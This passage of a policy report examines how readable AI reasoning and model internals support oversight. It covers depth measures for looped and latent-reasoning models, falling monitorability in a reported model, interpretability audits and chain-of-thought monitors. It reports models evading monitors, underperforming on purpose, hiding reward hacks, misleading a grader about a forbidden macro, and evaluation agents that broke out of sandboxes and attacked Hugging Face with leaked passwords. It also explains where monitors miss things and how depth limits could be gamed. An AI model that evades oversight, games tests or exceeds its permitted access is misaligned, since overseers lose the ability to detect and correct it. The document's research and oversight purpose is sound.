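- Its outputs come only from that original set of tokens, with no added vectors or invented symbols.
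- Nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

The last condition closes a loophole. Researchers can train a second network to turn a model's activations into text and back again. A developer could place such a network between the steps of a latent-reasoning model and call the reasoning readable because it passes through text. But if the network can rebuild the activations almost perfectly from the text, the text may be an arbitrary encoding that only looks like English, so Redwood's definition treats the whole chain as opaque.

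Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, does not affect the measure. Neither does training that garbles the written reasoning. Redwood accepts this so that a company can calculate the number from a model's design and training plan, without testing a finished model.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, a residual stream *d* numbers wide and a context of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

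*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets round up to a whole number. The logarithms come from adding numbers in pairs, since multiplying by a matrix involves many long sums. The context term is the sum over earlier tokens in attention. The 17 combines 7 steps for a head of 128 numbers, 2 for a feed-forward layer four times as wide as the stream, and 8 for other operations.

For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the logarithms are exactly 13 and 17:

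60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the width adds only 240, and extending the context to about a million tokens adds 180. Doubling the number of layers, or running them twice, doubles the total. So a limit on depth would leave developers nearly free to make models wider, train them on more data or give them longer contexts.

The state-space layers discussed earlier are also shallower than their token-by-token updates suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' general bound for recurrent networks grows with the number of tokens, but Mamba's updates are linear, so they can be grouped in any way without changing the result. In the earlier three-token example, the second update multiplies the state by 0.5 and adds −1, and the third multiplies by 0.8 and adds 4. Together they multiply by 0.4 and add 3.2. Applied to the first state of 3, this gives 4.4, the same answer as before. By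 merging updates in pairs, a circuit can combine 131,072 of them in 17 rounds. Redwood therefore rates both Mamba and Gated DeltaNet as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

The table applies these rules to the 60-layer example. The figures for diffusion assume 50 steps, each as deep as one ordinary pass.

| Design | What links one pass to the next | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with a chain of thought | Text | 5,160 |
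| Same model, looped twice | Vectors for one extra pass, then text | 10,320 |
| Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layers | Text, once a circuit merges the state updates | Moderately above 5,160 |
| Text diffusion that passes only tokens | Draft text | 5,160 |
| Text diffusion that also passes vectors | Draft text and vectors | 258,000 |
| 1,000 steps of COCONUT-style reasoning | Vectors | 5.2 million |
| 1,000 invented symbols | Symbols with no human meaning | 5.2 million |

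Sheffield and colleagues found no open chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly in open models because developers have improved reasoning by having models write more text. But a limit of 17,000 would leave most of these models room to add depth. The 60-layer example could loop three times and stay under it, at 15,480, while a fourth loop or a fourth latent step would take it to 20,640.

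### Where the measure misleads

Two definitions of depth can give very different numbers for the same model. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, so Redwood's approximation gives about 2,000, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound. The two groups allow different gates, and both calculate upper bounds that someone might still tighten. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way for both. A legal limit on depth would be easy to game if it didn't specify the calculation method.

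Depth also counts sequential steps regardless of how much computation each one does. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores far higher per layer than most transformers because of operations that run many times in sequence but involve very little arithmetic. One likely source is the mixing matrix described earlier. Its rows and columns must each sum to one, and software usually achieves this by rescaling rows and columns alternately over many rounds. Sheffield and colleagues call counting such steps this way a flaw in their definition, but they regard the extra depth of Kimi-K3, an open model with Gated DeltaNet layers, as somewhat concerning.

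Measuring depth can also miss a loss of readable communication between agents. Suppose 100 agents run in parallel, each taking 1,000 latent steps, and send each other messages in English. An auditor can at least read the messages. If the agents switch to exchanging vectors, the auditor can no longer do so, yet the depth barely changes. Because the agents run at the same time, a path that moves between them is still about 1,000 steps long. Redwood proposes a separate measure for such systems.

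A low score also does not guarantee that the text is honest or legible. A model could write gibberish and have the same depth as one that writes clear English. A shallow model could learn skills by imitating a deeper one, including how to hide messages in ordinary text, so Redwood wants companies to disclose when they train on deeper models' output.

### The GPT-6 Astra episode

The Information's September 1, 2026 report on Astra, mentioned earlier, identified OpenAI's technique as recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim explains that developers like the technique because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model.

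Safety researchers reacted within hours. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's depth measure, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Others were less alarmed and pointed out that a few extra loops do roughly what a few extra layers would.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same night that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which was released in 2023. Several critics welcomed this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had been among the most alarmed, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but still saw a race to the bottom on monitorability.

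OpenAI released the model two days after the report. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour, had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol overall, and that the worrying results came largely from tests in which it told the model to hide.

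Astra's monitorability fell partly because the model writes less, which leaves a monitor less to read. But length cannot account for the whole drop. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as reporting lower monitorability at most output lengths, even for a monitor that sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal one line of reasoning inside unrelated text. In one test, Astra had to solve maths problems alongside another task without alerting a monitor. It solved them, but the monitor, which had been told to look for irrelevant maths, detected this every time. OpenAI concluded that the risk may mostly be limited to misbehaviour that takes little written reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could hide its purpose without hiding all its reasoning. An agent that intended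 to delete evidence could openly work out file locations and backup times, as it would for routine maintenance, and leave only its motive unwritten.

By the end of that week, the argument had turned to what OpenAI owed the public. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate and report this property. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file such reports with the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

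OpenAI has confirmed much about Astra's behaviour but little about its design. Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to the chief scientist's post. The company has not published the number of loops or layers. It never published GPT-4's depth either, so outsiders cannot calculate Astra's absolute depth from a factor of two. The increase over Astra's immediate predecessor could also be larger than twofold. If that model was only 70% as deep as GPT-4 and Astra is twice as deep as GPT-4, depth rose almost threefold in one generation. Sheffield and colleagues consider a two- or threefold increase possible.

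### What OpenAI found across the model lifecycle

Before Astra, the published evidence was fairly encouraging. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) announced the test suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable and that longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI asked 13 reasoning models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. The best frontier model complied in 15.4% of cases and the worst in 0.1%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instructions, but still didn't follow them. OpenAI considered the low compliance encouraging because a model that cannot control its reasoning text probably cannot use it to deceive a monitor.

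That changed with Astra, which followed such instructions 60.9% of the time in chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, according to the system card. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the model before it, GPT-5.5 Thinking.

In November, OpenAI published a broader investigation of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text that other models wrote. It uses two proxies rather than measuring monitorability directly: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control the chain of thought when it writes one. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect.

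Pretraining affects how well a model reasons without writing. Researchers measure the success of pretraining with perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token in real text. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some architecture changes have the same effect.

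The second stand-in, a model's control over its reasoning, changes with later training. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. In its March results, control had fallen as training went on, but Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote in September that Astra was the first of the company's models in which control rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not fully explained the reversal. It concludes overall that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers make them more intelligent.

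draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for the link with pretraining and asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity relates to silent ability, as OpenAI has done. Some numbers appear in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a machine-written digest of the post. They include an estimate that an internal OpenAI model can complete tasks that take a person 25 minutes without visible reasoning, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. On the current trend, the figure would reach an hour in 2027. These estimates are rough, and a digest written by a model is weak authority for them.

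### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind report

Readable text was never a complete record of a model's reasoning. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers added hints to test questions and checked whether the model admitted using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it relied on one. Models can easily use such hints without writing about them, so the result is consistent with Dhoot's finding that models write out what they cannot work out internally. Anthropic has since disclosed in a risk report that it accidentally trained some models on their reasoning text, which can teach a model to make its written reasoning look better.

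Google DeepMind measured that effect in a small training run that was not part of any product, according to the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng, 2026). The model's reward depended partly on its visible reasoning. During training, signs of reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

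Cheng also reports that an older model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had more control over its reasoning than any other model available in October, including Astra. Nobody noticed this when it was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. Google DeepMind's training experiment changed the reward but not the architecture, so a developer can lose monitorability without adding loops to a model.

### Architecture or general capability?

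OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to causes other than architecture. Korbak cited a jump in intelligence. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki lists better pretraining, models' growing skill at reasoning about their own reasoning, and the mixing of reasoning with tool use and conversation, which developers have to supervise. If this is right, a rule on architecture would not address most of the problem.

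OpenAI's explanation is fairly convincing for control over the chain of thought. Its study traces the increase in that control to reinforcement learning and model-generated data, and following an instruction to avoid a word doesn't obviously require a deeper network. Training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This stage improved monitoring of three test models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded using other researchers' methods, for example by compressing it or training it to fool a monitor. A limit on network depth would neither cause nor prevent these effects of training.

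The causes of silent ability, meaning what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, are harder to separate. Better pretraining and extra loops both raise it, and Astra seems to have had both. Barlark reports that draganover fitted the trend to earlier models alone and found Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's published trend includes Astra, which pulls the line towards Astra and makes the model look ordinary. If the figures hold up, something besides lower perplexity changed between generations, and looping is an obvious candidate.

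However, Astra's architecture is not the only possible explanation for the gap, since new training data could have had a similar effect. A standard deviation measures how far Astra lies outside the usual scatter, not how much of the gap came from its architecture. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested Astra without a chain of thought, found it far ahead of earlier GPT models on maths but warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. The technology site Sify reports that Raschka, the researcher who catalogues model designs, considers the link between looping and Astra's hidden reasoning much weaker than headlines suggested. Sheffield and colleagues say only that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

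OpenAI could settle much of this by comparing two smaller models trained on the same data to the same perplexity, one looped and one not. If the looped model could do much more without writing out its reasoning, architecture would explain the difference. Without that comparison, the available evidence suggests that training and general capability account for most of Astra's control over its reasoning, and that architecture probably contributed to its ability to reason without writing, though nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much.

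A rule on architecture would therefore not have prevented most of what has gone wrong so far. Models of a fixed depth will keep getting better at using each pass, and their written reasoning will keep getting less informative. The case for such a rule depends on a change of design being able to cause a much larger loss than this gradual one. OpenAI's account allows for depth to double or triple in one generation, while 1,000 latent steps would multiply it by a thousand, enough for a model to finish long chains of reasoning without writing any text. A limit of 34,000, twice the depth of the deepest open model, would probably have let Astra through, but it would have stopped the 60-layer example at its seventh latent step.

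## Estimating what the access is worth for oversight

An interface is worth protecting if it lets overseers find problems they would otherwise miss. Researchers can measure this by giving auditors different levels of access to the same model, or by showing monitors different parts of the same record, and comparing what each finds.

### Looking for a planted flaw

Some researchers train a flaw into a model and then test whether auditors can find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such exercise at Anthropic, in which the auditors were AI agents.

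The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had built for an earlier exercise. Its training data included invented documents about a fake Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models (the models that score answers during training). The biases ranged from harmless, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, to harmful, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, so finding an individual bias was not enough.

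The agents could question the model. Depending on the test, they could also search its training data, consult a sparse autoencoder or use a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first describes a single activation from the residual stream, and the second predicts the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*, written ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Anthropic explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the descriptions can't be checked directly, and the accuracy of the rebuilt activation serves as a proxy for the accuracy of the text. After training, the autoencoders' squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

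In principle, the two networks could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The second network still rebuilt the activations almost as well, so the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The table shows how each tool affected the agents' chances of finding the root cause.

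| What else the agent could use | Adding the translator | Adding a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
| Conversation and all the training data | Agents won more often | No reliable gain |
| Conversation and only the data from the first training stage | No gain, because searching already worked well | No reliable gain |

In earlier attempts at this audit, success depended on access to the training data. The translator made that access unnecessary, which matters because outside auditors may not get the data. But when agents could search the right data, they often found the fake study almost immediately. They did worse with the full training data because they expected the fault to come from later training stages and mostly searched there.

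The translator helped agents explain the model's odd behaviour but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. It worked when it read a layer just before the middle of the network, but at a layer two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions often mentioned individual biases and never connected them to reward models. A rule that gave auditors the residual stream at only one layer could therefore give them a layer where the translator works less well.

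An invented study that names the root cause may leave a clearer trace in a model's activations than a flaw that arises by accident. The researchers also changed a grading guide to give more credit for evidence from model internals, which could have favoured their tool. They did check the new guide against 22 reports they had graded by hand. The exercise is good evidence that access to the stream can replace access to data, but weaker evidence of how often it would in a real audit.

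### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic has also used the translator on models with no planted flaw. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers noticed that early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the translator's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model began its reply in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

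In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a variable indicating that it had not. The descriptions included reasoning about how to mislead a grader, but the model's written output contained none of it.

The most systematic results concern models that suspect they are being tested. Such models may behave better during a test than in ordinary use, which would make the test misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses into descriptions, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. It did so in more than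 5% of responses on only one evaluation, which tests whether a model will use blackmail.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure of this suspicion changed when it should. Steering the model towards awareness of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting prompts to look like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations.

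These rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't estimate how often a model suspects a test. A response is flagged if any of its 50 sampled tokens is flagged, so a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. Random sampling can also miss a short passage. If only 1% of a response's tokens carry signs of suspicion, 50 random tokens will miss all of them about 60% of the time. This may partly explain why the translator found less suspicion on the blackmail evaluation than the model had put in writing. It can't be the whole reason, because even tokens next to the written suspicion gave no sign of it.

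The translator's output also contains fabricated details. For a text about Korean historical records, it included a specific source that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and further training did not reduce them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and confirm important findings by other methods.

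One of those confirmations used attention. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translator's descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before using the tool. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the output. The graph showed that the model attended more strongly to its earlier answer than to the tool's result.

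### Probes and translators in daily use

Developers also run tools like these on live traffic, including the misuse detectors in Google's Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. The later layers are, in order, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and human responders.

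OpenAI's use of probes in this system suggests that it finds them useful, but doesn't show how many incidents they catch that the later layers would miss. If only flagged activity goes on to the reviewer, a probe's misses matter more than its false alarms, because the reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but never receives the activity that the probe missed.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and working out how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that this has proved difficult, and that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on them in production, but Lindsey judges that they are not yet reliable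 enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

This shift affects which interfaces a rule should protect. Fully explaining a model would require access to queries, keys and attention patterns throughout the network, while the tools now in production mostly need the residual stream. Lindsey also argues that tools for reading activations are now more urgently needed, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

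### Reading the reasoning or only the actions

Since at least early 2025, OpenAI has been testing monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such monitors caught models subverting tests in coding tasks, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems.

The test suite that OpenAI released in December 2025 measures how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor. It has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, the researchers can establish some fact about the model's behaviour, and the monitor has to work it out. For example, some coding tasks are impossible to do honestly, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated. In another evaluation, the researchers warn the model in the prompt that it will not be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One model then wrote in its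 reasoning, "So choose C to be wrong," and without that line its answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

*Monitoring Monitorability* compares three kinds of monitor. The first can read only the chain of thought, the second only the model's actions and final answer, and the third everything. The paper scores each monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

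In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Even monitors that read only the reasoning did better, and those that read everything generally did best. Giving a monitor more time to think also helped more when it could read the chain of thought. Monitors generally scored quite low when they had only actions or short chains of thought.

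Researchers could also learn more from the reasoning by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". This helped most when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the question, because the models often admitted less in their answers than in that reasoning. Even with the full reasoning, monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

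The score does not depend on how common misbehaviour is, so researchers can use it to compare models that misbehave at different rates. But for the same reason, a high score does not rule out a large number of false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of conversations with misbehaviour and 99% of those without it scores 0.98. If one conversation in 1,000 involves misbehaviour, this monitor still raises about ten false alarms for every real case.

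The suite gives the strongest measurement of how much readable reasoning helps oversight, although it predates GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI notes that the same evaluations could test monitors that read activations, but it did not report that comparison, so the results don't show whether reading the chain of thought works better than reading the residual stream.

### The Hugging Face incident

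In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software to find a hidden code called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public. The next day, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The evaluator METR and Redwood Research investigated and counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, according to the summary in Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

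OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but had not turned them on for these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on July 19, so a working monitor could have warned the company more than a week earlier.

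This estimate is probably somewhat generous. OpenAI made it after the event, for a newer system than the one it had in July. During its wider review of the incident, it also used the investigation's findings to make its monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour. An earlier warning might not have led to action. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was.

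The incident also does not show how much a monitor gains from reading the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says that its auto-review system, another safeguard, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions, and it concludes in its technical report that the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe. The July 19 alert was also a response to actions, specifically unusual use of login credentials. OpenAI does not estimate how a chain-of-thought monitor would have performed compared with one that reads only actions.

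The reasoning was clearly more useful for explaining why the agents acted as they did. Most had already found the right flag by cheating, yet many went on attacking Hugging Face for days. Their chains of thought showed that some continued because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. The reasoning also showed that some agents recognised they might be going beyond their task. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token". Investigators would have struggled to tell from the actions alone whether an agent had misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

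OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These commitments are demanding, which suggests that OpenAI values readable reasoning even though it expects that reasoning to become less informative.

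### When the model reasons in vectors

A latent-reasoning model has no chain of thought for a monitor to read, but its activations are still available. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested in August how well activations can substitute for a chain of thought.

Models answered maths problems and common-sense questions with and without a hint in which the user suggested the right answer. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. A monitor had to detect this reliance from only the run with the hint. This is difficult because a model that gives the suggested answer may have reached it without help.

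All the models were versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and two reasoned in vectors, using methods called CODI and SIM-CoT. The researchers trained them further to rely on hints, because some did not do so at first. They then compared a probe trained on activations from the answer with a language model trained to classify the visible text.

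The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The first figure in each cell is for the kind of problem the monitor was trained on, and the second is for a different dataset. Ferreira and colleagues report the second figure and the change between the two, so the first is calculated from those and is accurate to within rounding.

| How the model reasons | Maths, text monitor | Maths, probe | Questions, text monitor | Questions, probe |
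|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 0.92, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| No reasoning steps | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.90 | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.94, 0.88 |
| CODI (latent) | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.90, 0.87 | 0.78, 0.64 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT (latent) | 0.81, 0.78 | 0.90, 0.85 | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.78, 0.53 |

On familiar maths problems, probes worked about as well on the latent-reasoning models as on the model that wrote out its reasoning. Using the logit lens to turn the latent steps into rough text also raised the text monitor's score on both latent models from 0.81 to 0.89.

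Written reasoning helped on maths because it often showed that the model had used the hint. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculated step 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it did not. On the common-sense questions, the model could write plausible support for almost any answer, so the reasoning revealed much less. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability in their tests depended more on the task and the access to internals than on whether the reasoning was written.

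The result is a fair objection to the claim that latent reasoning always prevents overseers from seeing what a model is doing. But copying a suggested answer takes almost no reasoning, so the study doesn't show how well a probe would detect a long plan that a large model worked out in vectors. The probes were also less reliable on unfamiliar questions, where the score for SIM-CoT fell from 0.78 to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

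Probes also need examples of the behaviour they detect. Ferreira and colleagues could supply these because they knew which answers had changed. A monitor that reads English needs only a description of what to look for. An ordinary language model with written instructions and no special training scored 0.88 on the written maths reasoning, close to the trained monitor's 0.92. This flexibility matters most for behaviour nobody anticipated, such as agents that build a message board out of a package server.

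### Ranking the interfaces

The table ranks the interfaces by what overseers have achieved with them in the work described so far.

| Rank | Interface | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readable reasoning | Beat monitoring of actions in almost all of OpenAI's settings; explained the agents' motives in the Hugging Face incident | Models can leave out what they don't need to write |
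| 2 | Residual stream | Led agents to a planted flaw without training data; revealed unwritten suspicion of tests | Probes need examples, and translators make false claims |
| 3 | Attention patterns | Helped explain why Opus 4.6 ignored a tool's result | Confirmed a lead that came from the residual stream |
| 4 | Expert routing | Makes audit copies of mixture-of-experts models more faithful | Supports other tools more than it finds problems itself |
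| 5 | Separate attention projections | Let researchers trace why a head attends to a token | None of the audit findings above depended on them |

Readable reasoning ranks first, narrowly ahead of the residual stream, because its benefit has been measured in more settings and because it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The two complement each other, since the residual stream can reveal what a model does not write. If models keep writing less of their reasoning, the order could reverse.

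The order of the last three is much less certain. Anthropic's auditors worked mainly with tools that read the residual stream, so they had little chance to find anything with queries or router scores. A low rank means an interface has contributed little to these findings, and better tools could change that.

The main proposals for a rule, from Redwood Research and the Frontier Model Forum, concern readable reasoning, which also has the greatest measured benefit. A rule requiring hook points and separate attention projections would fit current practice less well. A latent-reasoning model could fully comply with it, and these audits used separate projections less than any other interface. Hook points do cover the residual stream, but almost every current design keeps some version of it, and the usual obstacle for outside auditors is getting permission to read it.

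Counting methods instead of findings gives a slightly different result, because most of the representative methods in Blum and colleagues' survey need only the output of the feed-forward layer. A list of protected hook points should therefore include that output as well as the stream.

Some of the most useful access in these audits was to the model's weights and training data, not to an interface. Anthropic's researchers needed the weights to build the translator, because both of its networks start as copies of the model. Agents that could search the right training data found the fake Oxford study without looking inside the model. A developer could keep every hook point in place and still withhold the weights and the data.

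## Estimating what the requirement would cost

A requirement to keep models auditable could slow computation, rule out useful designs, create engineering work and expose secrets. These burdens would fall on different people. Slower computation raises the developer's bills and may mean higher prices or longer waits for users. If a rule forbids a better design, the developer and its users lose the improvement. Building and maintaining access for audits takes engineering work, which today often falls to volunteers. Leaked secrets hurt the developer if a rival learns them, and the public if someone steals or misuses the model.

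### Slower computation

The extra computing for an audit copy is the share of traffic it reruns, multiplied by its cost per request relative to normal service. If a developer reruns 1% of traffic in a copy that costs five times as much, the extra computing is

0.01 × 5 = 0.05

or 5% of the current total. Serving all users from the slow copy would instead multiply the total by five, an increase of 400%. For a developer that spends $1 billion a year answering requests, the first option costs $50 million and the second $4 billion.

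The factor of five is only an example. At the tenfold slowdown mentioned earlier for a common research library, rerunning 1% of traffic would add 10% to computing costs. But rerunning a recorded reply can cost less than this, because the copy can process all the reply's tokens at once instead of writing them one by one.

A random 1% sample will usually miss a single incident. If the same misbehaviour occurs in 100 conversations, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The developer can improve these odds by rerunning conversations that lightweight live monitors flag. Such monitors slowed serving by about 2% on average in the OrigaMI tests described earlier.

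### What looped models gain

A ban on looped models would give up whatever advantage they have over ordinary ones. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), shows that the size of this advantage depends on what researchers hold equal when comparing the two and on how they measure quality.

Looping helps a lot when the number of weights is held equal. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a looped model and an ordinary one, each with 1.4 billion weights, on the same 310 billion tokens. The looped model could run its 24 layers up to four times per token, and with all four loops it scored higher than the ordinary model on all 12 benchmarks. But it did about four times as much computation, which the developer could have used for a larger ordinary model.

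The researchers trained an ordinary model with 72 separate layers and 3.9 billion weights. It does as much computation per token as the looped model does in three loops.

| Test | Ordinary, 1.4 billion | Looped three times, 1.4 billion | Ordinary, 3.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 82.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 54.1 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| DROP (reading) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
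| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.5 | 55.9 | 58.2 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 67.9 |

The larger ordinary model scored slightly higher on maths and reading and much higher on common sense. Training the looped model also took about 1.4 times as much computation, because it used all four loops. The looped model's main advantage is that it needs only 37% as many weights. Under a ban, a developer could get similar or better results from the larger model but would need nearly three times as much memory to store it.

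In this case, a ban would also do little to improve oversight. Both models run 72 layers between one written token and the next, so their opaque serial depth is about the same.

Looping looks worse when researchers hold training computation equal. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models, all 20 layers deep, with different amounts of looping. They found that a looped model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with

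*N*_once + *r*^0.46 × *N*_loop

weights, where *N*_once counts the weights the model uses once per token, *N*_loop counts the weights in the repeated block, and *r* is the number of loops. Suppose each part has 100 million weights and the block runs four times. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, the model performs like an ordinary one with 290 million weights, but each token costs as much to process as in a model with 500 million.

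Better designs can narrow this gap. Passing several parallel residual streams between loops raised the exponent to 0.65, so the model in the example would perform like one with about 350 million weights.

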